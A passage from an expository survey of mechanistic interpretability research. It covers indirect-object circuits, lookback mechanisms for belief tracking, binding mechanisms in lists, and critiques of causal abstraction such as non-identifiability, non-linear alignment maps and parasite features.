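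The researchers therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. The smaller circuit clearly failed. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random heads or all heads of one type, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left a difference of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, not far below the original gap. These sets mixed heads of several types, and the researchers could not say what was missing.

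The MLP blocks are one known omission. Removing all of them except the first lowers the gap to −1.1, so the model ranks the wrong name higher. Wang and colleagues did not work out what the blocks contribute, or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

The algorithm also does not fully describe the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names occurred twice. Step 2 then removes both names and leaves no answer. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent without the extra sentence and 0.4 percent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The increase in errors is expected if the model detects repeated names, but it was still right in 77 percent of cases, so it must have used something beyond the three steps.

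These findings all come from one small model. In GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that directly affect the output did not fit the name mover pattern. Schiffman has since compared the subspaces that six language models use for IOI.

### Tracking beliefs with lookbacks

In a classic psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say that Sally expects the marble to be in the basket. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models handle simpler stories about belief. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains.

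The proposed algorithm begins by giving everything an ordering ID, a label for whether it is the first or second of its kind. Bob is character 1, the bottle is object 1 and beer is drink 1. Carla, the cup and coffee all get the number 2. The question about Carla's cup then takes four steps:

1. Beside each drink, store the IDs of its character and object. Beer gets (1, 1) and coffee gets (2, 2).
2. Look up the IDs of the character and object in the question. Carla and the cup give (2, 2).
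3. Find the drink with the matching pair and retrieve the drink's own ID, which is 2.
4. Find the drink with ID 2 and retrieve the word, "coffee".

For Carla and the bottle, the pair would be (2, 1), which matches neither drink.

Step 3 is the binding lookback and step 4 is the answer lookback. In any lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to some stored content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to the later token. In step 3, the pair (2, 2) is both pointer and address, and the payload is the drink's ID, which becomes the pointer for step 4. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this arrangement because they process the story before the question, so it helps to label information for later use.

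Nothing in the four steps refers to a transformer. Prakash and colleagues state explicitly that the variables of their causal model have roles that do not depend on the details of the architecture, and a programmer could write the whole procedure as a few table lookups. The connection with the network comes entirely from the alignment map. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model released by Meta, it looks like this:

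| Variable | Where in the text | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| IDs of characters and objects | At the words for them in the story | 20–34 |
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | At the drinks | 33–38 |
| Pointer of the answer lookback | At the last token of the prompt | 34–52 |
| The answer itself | At the last token of the prompt | After 56 |

The most informative interchange intervention tests the answer pointer. The base is the story above, where the answer is "coffee". In the source story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the source run to the base run. If those activations contain the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If they contain a pointer to the first drink, it should answer "beer", which is the first drink in the base story but the right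 answer to neither story.

The model answered "beer" when the researchers copied activations from layers 34 to 52. When they copied activations from after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 test cases (100 percent IIA), because by then it had replaced the pointer with the word.

A second experiment tested the binding lookback. The source had the same characters, objects and drinks, but its two sentences came in the opposite order, so beer was drink 2. The researchers copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in the source to the same words in the base. This changed the words' labels without moving the words. The model then answered the question about Carla's cup with "beer", most reliably in layers 33 to 38.

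The algorithm also correctly predicts when an intervention will fail. Changing the IDs at the characters and objects did not affect Llama's answer, as expected if the address and the pointer both come from those IDs and still match. When the researchers also held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, Llama switched to the other drink, as the algorithm predicts.

Prakash and colleagues ran these experiments on the three models that answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly in each version of the task: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each model, they used only stories it got right. The same algorithm fitted all three models, but it could not be in the same layers in each, because the Qwen model has only 48 layers and cannot produce its answer after layer 56.

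The alignment can change within one network. On BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories, Llama-3-70B-Instruct seemed to use the same steps in similar layers, although the researchers could not repeat every experiment on that set. But the model held the answer pointer in a very different subspace than it did for the simple stories.

### What the lookback account leaves out

A second version of the task adds sentences about who can see whom. If Bob can observe Carla, he should know what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues propose that the models handle this with another lookback, in which the visibility sentence gets its own ID. In Llama, replacing the activations at that sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those at the question and answer changed it after layer 31. In between, the researchers had to replace both to change the answer. A lookback would produce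 this gap, because a new address does not match an old pointer. They could not establish what the payload is, though it may be the ordering ID of the character whom Bob observes. When they added a third character, all three models could still do the task without visibility sentences, but none could do it reliably with them.

Lookbacks may also not be the only route. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that a belief stated directly in the text reaches the same internal slot without a lookback.

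It is also unclear how much of this is specific to beliefs, since the four steps would work equally well for any two labels that pick out a third. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares false-belief stories with two tasks that involve no minds, one about an out-of-date photograph and one about Python code. In the code task, changing the list `a` after `b = a.copy()` leaves `b` with the old value, whereas after `b = a` the change shows up in both.

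In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a group of attention heads in layers 29 to 35 responds when a belief no longer matches the world, and heads in layers 36 to 46 then retrieve the answer. Each head in the first group had a similar effect in all three tasks, which involved beliefs, photographs and code. The heads' effects had a correlation of 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks, and 0.87 between the belief and code tasks.

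Sahin and colleagues also measured how activations in these heads differ between prompts where the two match and prompts where they do not. Adding the difference from the photograph task shifted the model's answers to belief questions by 23.2 points on the score gap, slightly more than the 20.9 from the belief task. The belief difference transferred less well. On code prompts, it had only 36 percent of the effect of the code difference. Much of what looks like reasoning about beliefs therefore seems to be a general way of tracking outdated information, although Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

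### Three ways to find an item in a list

With two or three characters, ordering IDs work well. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists of up to 20 clauses. A short version shows the idea. In the base text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The model could find the answer by three mechanisms:

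- The positional mechanism notes that Tim is in the fourth clause and retrieves the food or drink from that clause. This is the ordering ID method.
- The lexical mechanism searches for the clause that contains "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer, "tea", which it picked up earlier.

In a normal run, all three lead to "tea". To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a source text in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the last token, from just before the model retrieves the answer, into the base run. Each mechanism then gives a different answer:

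| Mechanism | Information from the source | Answer on the base text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second clause | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | – | tea |

A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose the question is who loves tea. "Tim" comes before "tea", so the activations at "Tim" cannot contain information about tea, and a search for "tea" cannot find "Tim" directly. The model stores a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it to "Tim".

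Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the copied activations contain a pointer or simply the word "pie". They changed the source so that its answer was "cod", which appears nowhere in the base text. The model would answer "cod" if the activations contained the word itself, but not if they contained only a pointer, which would have no target in the base text. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied activations from one layer later, after retrieval.

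Which mechanism dominates depends partly on the clause's place in the list. For the first and last clauses in a list of 20, the positional mechanism controls the output almost alone. For middle clauses, it accounts for only about 20 percent of outputs. Many of the other outputs are items from neighbouring clauses, because the model's information about position is less precise in the middle of the list. A simple classifier can read the first and last positions from the activations but confuses the middle ones.

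The second is the answer's place within its clause. In these middle clauses, the main supplement is the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first, as in the question of who loves tea, and the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last. In clauses with three items, both contribute if the answer is the middle one.

This pattern held in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each tested on two tasks. Two of the models also showed it on eight further tasks.

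### How well the mixture predicts the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms into one causal model, which gives each item i in the list a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. The first term is a bell curve around i_P, whose width σ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms add to the score of a single item. The researchers fitted the weights w and the width to the outputs of Gemma-2-2B after interventions, and tested the result on combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R that they had not used for fitting. They measured how similar the predicted probabilities were to the model's, with 1 meaning identical:

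| Description | Answer first in clause | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

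The standard account until then, which used only exact position, does worse than giving every item the same probability, because it assigns all the probability to one item and is often wrong.

The standard account fits short lists. With two or three clauses, every clause is at or near an end of the list, where the positional mechanism works well. A researcher who tested only short lists would get a high IIA for a clean algorithm and have no reason to suspect that the model was also doing something else. Ordinary outputs would not reveal the other mechanisms either, since all three normally lead to the same answer.

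Pîslar and colleagues' combined models assign each input to one algorithm. They inspired Gur-Arieh and colleagues' model, but in that model the mechanisms all act on the same input and their contributions add up. So there may be no single algorithm that the network uses, even for one prompt.

To get this better fit with 20 clauses, the researchers use a formula with 44 fitted numbers, which they fit separately for each place of the answer within its clause. The formula predicts the model's behavior very well, but it explains less than a list of steps would. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the clauses, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the positional one less precise. They suggest that this could help explain why language models often fail to use information in the middle of long texts.

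There may be other mechanisms. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) points out that real texts state several relations about each person, and describes a grid-like code with one cell for each combination of entity and relation. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports a binding task that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do but the smaller models under study could not. Those two models may have mechanisms that nobody has yet described.

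### The architecture changes the mixture

All nine of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) in every layer. RoPE encodes the distance between two tokens by rotating attention queries and keys according to their positions. Many newer models are hybrids, which vary the method between layers or leave out position information in some layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the interventions on 13 standard RoPE models and nine hybrids. They found the same three mechanisms in all 22 models, but in different proportions. The positional mechanism had the largest share in every standard model, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share in every hybrid. The positional share ranged from 65 percent in Qwen2.5-72B to 22 percent in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

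These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models trained with the same settings. The first used RoPE and full attention in every layer. The second limited attention in half of its layers to a short window of text, which did not weaken the positional mechanism. The third also dropped RoPE from the full-attention layers, and its ratio of positional to other retrieval was 0.14, compared with 0.30 in the first model. A classifier identified an item's ordering ID from the activations 95 percent of the time in the first model and 83 percent in the third. It identified the object paired with the item about 99 percent of the time in both.

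The models with different mechanisms also behaved differently. On a test of retrieving several values from a long text, the third model scored 81 percent and the first scored 35 percent. But when the models had to pick one key out of four that shared half their words, the first scored 85 percent and the third scored 57 percent.

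## Does passing the tests prove that the network runs the algorithm?

In one test of the lookback algorithm, Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave the predicted answer in all 80 cases. Concluding from this that the model runs the algorithm requires two assumptions. The first is that no conflicting algorithm would have passed the same test. The second is that the test's intervention worked through a mechanism that the network also uses when nobody intervenes. Critics have found networks for which one or the other assumption is false.

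### Many explanations of one small network

The function XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and return 1 if either check succeeds. The two methods have different intermediate steps but always give the same output.

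In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, which is infeasible for a language model.

The bottom-up search tested each subset of neurons and connections as a network of its own, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. An interpretation of a circuit treats every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value follows from the gates before it. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The top-down search started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for their intermediate steps. It found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), counting nested ones only once, and these included alignments for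 both algorithms.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can single out one set of values for its parameters. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues call the tests non-identifiable, because several incompatible explanations can pass them. In their count, two explanations are incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A difference in algorithm is more serious, because two algorithms with different steps are conflicting accounts of what the network computes, whereas a network may contain several copies of an intermediate step, in which case more than one location is correct. The figure of 159 therefore exaggerates the disagreement, but two perfectly aligned algorithms are enough to show that a perfect IIA does not settle which one the network runs.

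The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of bottom-up explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of top-down alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The bottom-up figures are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one top-down alignment, and none had exactly one bottom-up explanation.

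Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no significant change between four and six. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, because a network that learns more tasks should have less spare capacity. Language models are very large but also learn a huge number of tasks, so it is hard to tell from these results which effect would dominate.

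### Can stricter tests narrow the field?

One response is that we don't need a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. If the purpose of an explanation is to predict and control a network, several good ones may be no worse than one. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree on everything the researcher wants to predict, but agreement on every intervention tested so far doesn't guarantee that.

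Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that using one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which we can rule out wrong circuits by testing more interventions, but not by preferring simpler circuits. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Without interventions, a circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B both always give the right output, and they are the same size, so we can't choose between them by size. If we set A to 0 when the input is 1, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the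 full network outputs 1 but the circuit with only B outputs 0, so only the circuit with both nodes passes every test.

This remedy works for circuits that leave something out, but it helps less with the top-down alignments, which had already passed every interchange intervention on the algorithm's variables. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, including those of the parts it omits, and to give causal reasons for omitting those parts.

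It would also help to know which differences between descriptions matter. Suppose a variable occupies a block of several activations. Rotating the activations within that block changes all the numbers, but a researcher can still read or set the variable using the whole block. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that reversible changes within blocks, together with rearrangements of the coordinates, always preserve the match between blocks and variables, and that no larger class of changes is guaranteed to do so.

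The counterexample uses two binary variables, X1 and X2, and the new coordinates Y1 = X1 XOR X2 and Y2 = X2. This change loses no information, because X1 equals Y1 XOR Y2, but reading X1 now takes both coordinates. Setting X1 to 0 now requires copying the value of Y2 into Y1, instead of simply fixing one part of the system. Some changes that mix blocks do preserve a particular algorithm, so each case needs checking. Still, the result gives researchers a reason to treat two descriptions as the same when they differ only in the coordinates inside a block.

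Méloux and colleagues accept that networks with a handful of neurons differ drastically from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues found competing circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternatives are more common when a model's confidence in its answer is low.

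### Any algorithm fits if the alignment map is free enough

Distributed alignment search usually restricts the alignment map to rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

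- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. This is almost certain to hold for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.
- For every layer and every possible output, there are some activations that would lead to that output.
- The network has room for the algorithm. It must be possible to assign the variables to neurons in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
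- The network solves the task.

The theorem applies to interchange interventions.

A simple algorithm for IOI illustrates the idea of the proof. Call the two names A and B in order of appearance. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the pattern is ABBA, because the answer is Mary. If Mary gives the drink, the pattern is ABAB. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the pattern, and outputs A or B accordingly. Now take any layer of the network:

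1. Each sentence has its own activations in this layer, so in principle we can work out the sentence from them, and the pattern from the sentence. The alignment map writes the pattern into one coordinate and keeps the information about the sentence in the others.
2. The researcher replaces the pattern coordinate with its value from another sentence. The other coordinates still identify the original sentence. Together with the new pattern, they determine which name the algorithm predicts.
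3. Some activations in this layer would make the network output that name. When the researcher converts the coordinates back into activations, the map returns those.

For an algorithm with more variables, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to keep track of earlier variables and any changes to them.

The network contributes very little here beyond keeping different sentences distinct and being able to produce either name. The map recognizes the pattern and chooses the name. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, since the map depends on complete knowledge of the network's states.

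### Perfect scores on random networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice. To test this, Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained small reversible neural networks to serve as alignment maps.

They returned to the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, IIA again dropped in the third layer, which suggests that the network has already combined the two equality checks. With the more flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The conclusion about the third layer therefore depends on assuming that the network stores its variables linearly. The flexible maps also reached an IIA above 80 percent on untrained networks with random weights.

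The exception was the version that only stores the identity of the first object. It stayed at around 50 percent IIA with every kind of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Further experiments suggested that the reversible networks used to search for it were too small. So vacuous alignments are not always easy to produce.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the ABBA/ABAB algorithm for IOI in the middle layer of models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task. But with random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100 percent. The small models scored somewhat lower after full training.

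However, the complexity of the map matters. The largest model began to learn IOI at around training step 3,000, and as it learned the task, simpler maps were enough to reach a nearly perfect IIA. An eight-layer map reached this score at every stage of training, including the start, while maps with one or two layers reached it only later. A linear map came close to a perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

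This is some reason to trust a variable more when a simple map can find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found linear maps whose IIA was higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map may do part of the task itself.

The non-linear representation dilemma is the problem of deciding which maps to allow between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, but with unrestricted maps they can find any variable they like. A similar problem arose earlier with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself, and researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

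### Rocks, programs and the parts of a system

The theorem resembles earlier triviality arguments in philosophy. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the idea that a system runs a program whenever we can pair the system's successive states with the program's. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we pair the first with the program's first state, the second with its second, and so on, then by that standard the rock runs the program, as well as any other program with the same number of steps.

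The philosopher David Chalmers answered that the pairing must preserve the program's causal structure. Each component of the program's state must correspond to its own part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never arise. We only paired one series of the rock's states with the program's after the fact, so we have no reason to think that the rock would have followed the program if something had gone differently.

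Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument because it still holds under demands of this kind. The researcher can change one variable while leaving the others alone, and the network responds as the algorithm predicts each time. This is possible because the alignment map also determines what counts as a part. Requiring every part to be a group of whole neurons would stop the theorem from applying, but it would also rule out variables that seem genuine, such as the rotated equality checks in the trained networks.

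### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but it does not guarantee that the network uses the variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about an English language model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the key is", "the keys are"). We add one neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but give it no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

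An absurd algorithm might use a singular verb after masculine subjects and a plural verb after feminine ones. The model does not do this, but an interchange intervention can make it look as if gender controls the verb.

For example, suppose that a second coordinate controls the verb, with −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. "The man" then has coordinates (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" has (1, −0.5). The researcher picks the direction halfway between the two axes, (1, 1)/√2, and replaces the man's value along it with the woman's. The woman's value is higher by √2, so the intervention adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1), and the result is (0, 0.5). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model continues "the man" with "are".

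The intervention used information about gender from a neuron that the model ignores to change a coordinate that affects the verb but has nothing to do with gender. The model itself doesn't connect the two. Replacing both coordinates with their values for the woman would have left the verb singular.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. It needs a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, and a steering direction, which changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can combine the two whenever the groups are far enough apart and compact enough. The map has to stretch differences along the discriminative direction by some factor k and turn them into movement along the steering direction. This leads to two requirements:

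- Switching between groups must change the output. States in different groups differ by at least 2δ_disc along the discriminative direction, and a movement of ε_max + δ_steer takes any state across to the other output. So k · 2δ_disc must be larger than ε_max + δ_steer. (Here ε_max is the largest value that any state has along the steering direction, and δ_steer is the value beyond which the output is certain.)
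- Switching within a group must not change the output. States in the same group can differ by up to ε_spread, and the nearest state is ε_gap away from the threshold δ_steer. So k · ε_spread must be smaller than ε_gap.

A suitable k exists if

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc)

None of these quantities depends on whether the network connects the two directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove a version for pure rotations, under stricter conditions.

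### Parasites in real language models

The thought experiment uses an artificial neuron, but real models contain many directions that separate inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tried the absurd gender rule on a Pythia model with one billion parameters. They used a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two of the coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. On sentences not used for training, changing this "gender" variable strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs. Rotations alone had a less consistent effect.

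No researcher would propose the gender rule, so a parasite of this sort does little harm. Their other main example is more troubling because people might well believe the algorithm. To add 27 and 64, we add the ones digits, get 11, and carry 1 to the tens. Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99 percent of such two-digit sums, and an existing benchmark includes a "carry" variable as a proposed part of the model's method. If the variable is real, copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into the run on 27 + 64 should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to find the variable, but the intervention worked with the slightly more flexible map.

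To check what the map had found, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved prompts to many points in the two-dimensional space it had picked out and recorded the model's answers. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten along the other, so moving a sum towards the opposite group did not in itself change the answer. For comparison, they repeated the procedure on real agreement in number between subjects and verbs. There, each group of prompts already lay in the region where the model produces the matching verb form, as one would expect if the model uses the variable.

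They then removed the two-dimensional space from the model's activations. Accuracy on the sums was 98.8 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for the intact model and an average of 99.12 percent after removing random two-dimensional spaces. The model evidently doesn't need this space to add. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because language models sometimes compensate for a removed component.

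It is also hard to define when two directions are unrelated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave this informal but offer two signs. The concepts may have nothing to do with each other, or moving along one direction may not affect the output boundary set by the other. The gender rule clearly shows the first sign. A carry and a change of ten belong together in arithmetic, so the case against the carry variable depends on the geometry and the removal experiment. The same procedure could also connect the carry direction to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten, which supports the case because such changes make no sense as a method of addition.

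### The earlier dispute about illusions

Researchers had argued about a special case of this problem three years earlier. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned of an "interpretability illusion" that arises from combining two directions. One is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but normally stays constant.

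Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The third neuron normally carries the signal, since the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, with a value of 0 for every input. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, replacing the base's value along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the source's changes the hidden neurons from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though the intervention didn't change the third neuron.

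Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using IOI sentences to search for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first. They searched separately in the MLP block of layer 8, which seems to play no significant role in the circuit, and in the residual stream after that layer, where the name movers read this information. In the table, a reduction of more than 100 percent means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

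| What the researchers replaced | Reduction in the gap between right and wrong name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
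| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing everything in the MLP block slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction in it cut the gap almost in half. Most of this effect vanished when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same change.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to both the concept and the evidence. Activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect later parts of a network, so even a genuine variable may have a disconnected part. The paper's example is the copying network, where the third neuron is the obvious carrier of the signal. That neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By the paper's calculation,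 intervening with the remainder alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the test for illusions would reject the correct answer.

This calculation depends on whether the remainder is rescaled to length 1 before it is used, as it is in Makelov and colleagues' method. Wu and colleagues do not rescale it, and they state that doing so would make the drop larger. In this example, rescaling removes the drop, and the output is 5. The illusory direction has the same rescaled remainder, so it gives the same result. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in the copying network, and Wu and colleagues' wider point still holds after this correction.

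They consider the GPT-2 result a failure to find anything, because the MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the intervention lowers this to 0.5025, the gap between the two names shrinks by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the reduction in the gap by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

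*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) returns to these figures and notes that a learned direction can have a larger effect than replacing the whole state at the same place. This is a useful warning sign for the MLP block, where replacing the whole state had a slightly negative effect. The sign needs careful interpretation, though, because the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole state, at 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent.

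Parasite features are harder to dismiss than the original illusions. Their discriminative direction need not be disconnected, since the network may use it for something else, and their steering direction may be active in ordinary use. So the defence that harmless variables also have disconnected parts does not apply to them. One also cannot say that the search found nothing, because the carry intervention changed the answers as predicted.

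### What prediction on new inputs can settle

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept much of this criticism but do not give up on causal abstraction. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some translation of the network's variables makes the two match under intervention. They include even the strange translations in the theorem, because those would also give a researcher control over the network. But this is a minimal notion of implementation, and meeting it does not make the algorithm a good explanation.

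They illustrate the difference with another circuit for hierarchical equality. Its first variable, D1, records whether the first pair matches. Its second, D2, is the final answer, computed directly from all four objects without a separate variable for the second pair. Yet the second pair matches exactly when D1 equals D2, so a change of variables turns this circuit into the usual algorithm with two equality checks. The interventions become awkward, because to make the circuit behave as if the first pair matched, we must set D1 to 1 and also rewire D2 to depend only on the second pair. Many people would deny that this circuit really runs the usual algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the underlying complaint is about explanation.

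Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that if we only wanted to explain one fixed behaviour of one system, it is hard to see what we could ask for beyond a match under intervention. But researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, and they want to know how it will handle other inputs or change with more training. A good explanation should support such predictions. For example, if a child who can do the equality task with shapes and faces has learned the general algorithm, she should also manage it with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

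This requirement deals with much of the objection from unrestricted maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' flexible maps passed an ordinary test on new IOI sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The maps had learned how to handle particular names, so when researchers choose new inputs, they have to change whatever a memorizing map could rely on.

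The requirement helps much less with the XOR network. XOR has only four inputs, and every correct algorithm gives the same answers for them, so no new input could distinguish the explanations. Predictions about further training might, since one set of intermediate steps could be easier to adapt to a new task than another. For larger tasks, new inputs can rule out an algorithm that works only on familiar examples, but they can't distinguish two algorithms that are correct on every input.

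Parasite features can pass or fail this test. The gender rule fails immediately, because the model continues "the woman" with "is" when nobody intervenes. The carry algorithm gives the right answer to every sum, and its interventions also worked on sums outside the training set. An algorithm can therefore make good predictions on new inputs even if it includes a variable that the model does not use.

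Geiger, Harding and Icard also hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries the relevant information, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. The carry variable meets the first condition but apparently not the second. The third suggests a test that requires no intervention. Llama gets just under 1 percent of the two-digit sums wrong. If it used this variable, some of those wrong answers should be off by ten, and the variable should have the wrong value in those cases.

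## Does a different circuit mean a different algorithm?

Two models that perform a task with matching sets of components probably use a similar method. If the sets barely overlap, the methods could still be the same, because a single network can contain many different circuits for the same task. Even a tiny network for XOR contained 85 valid circuits, and the same happens on a larger scale in language models.

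### The same steps, carried out by different heads

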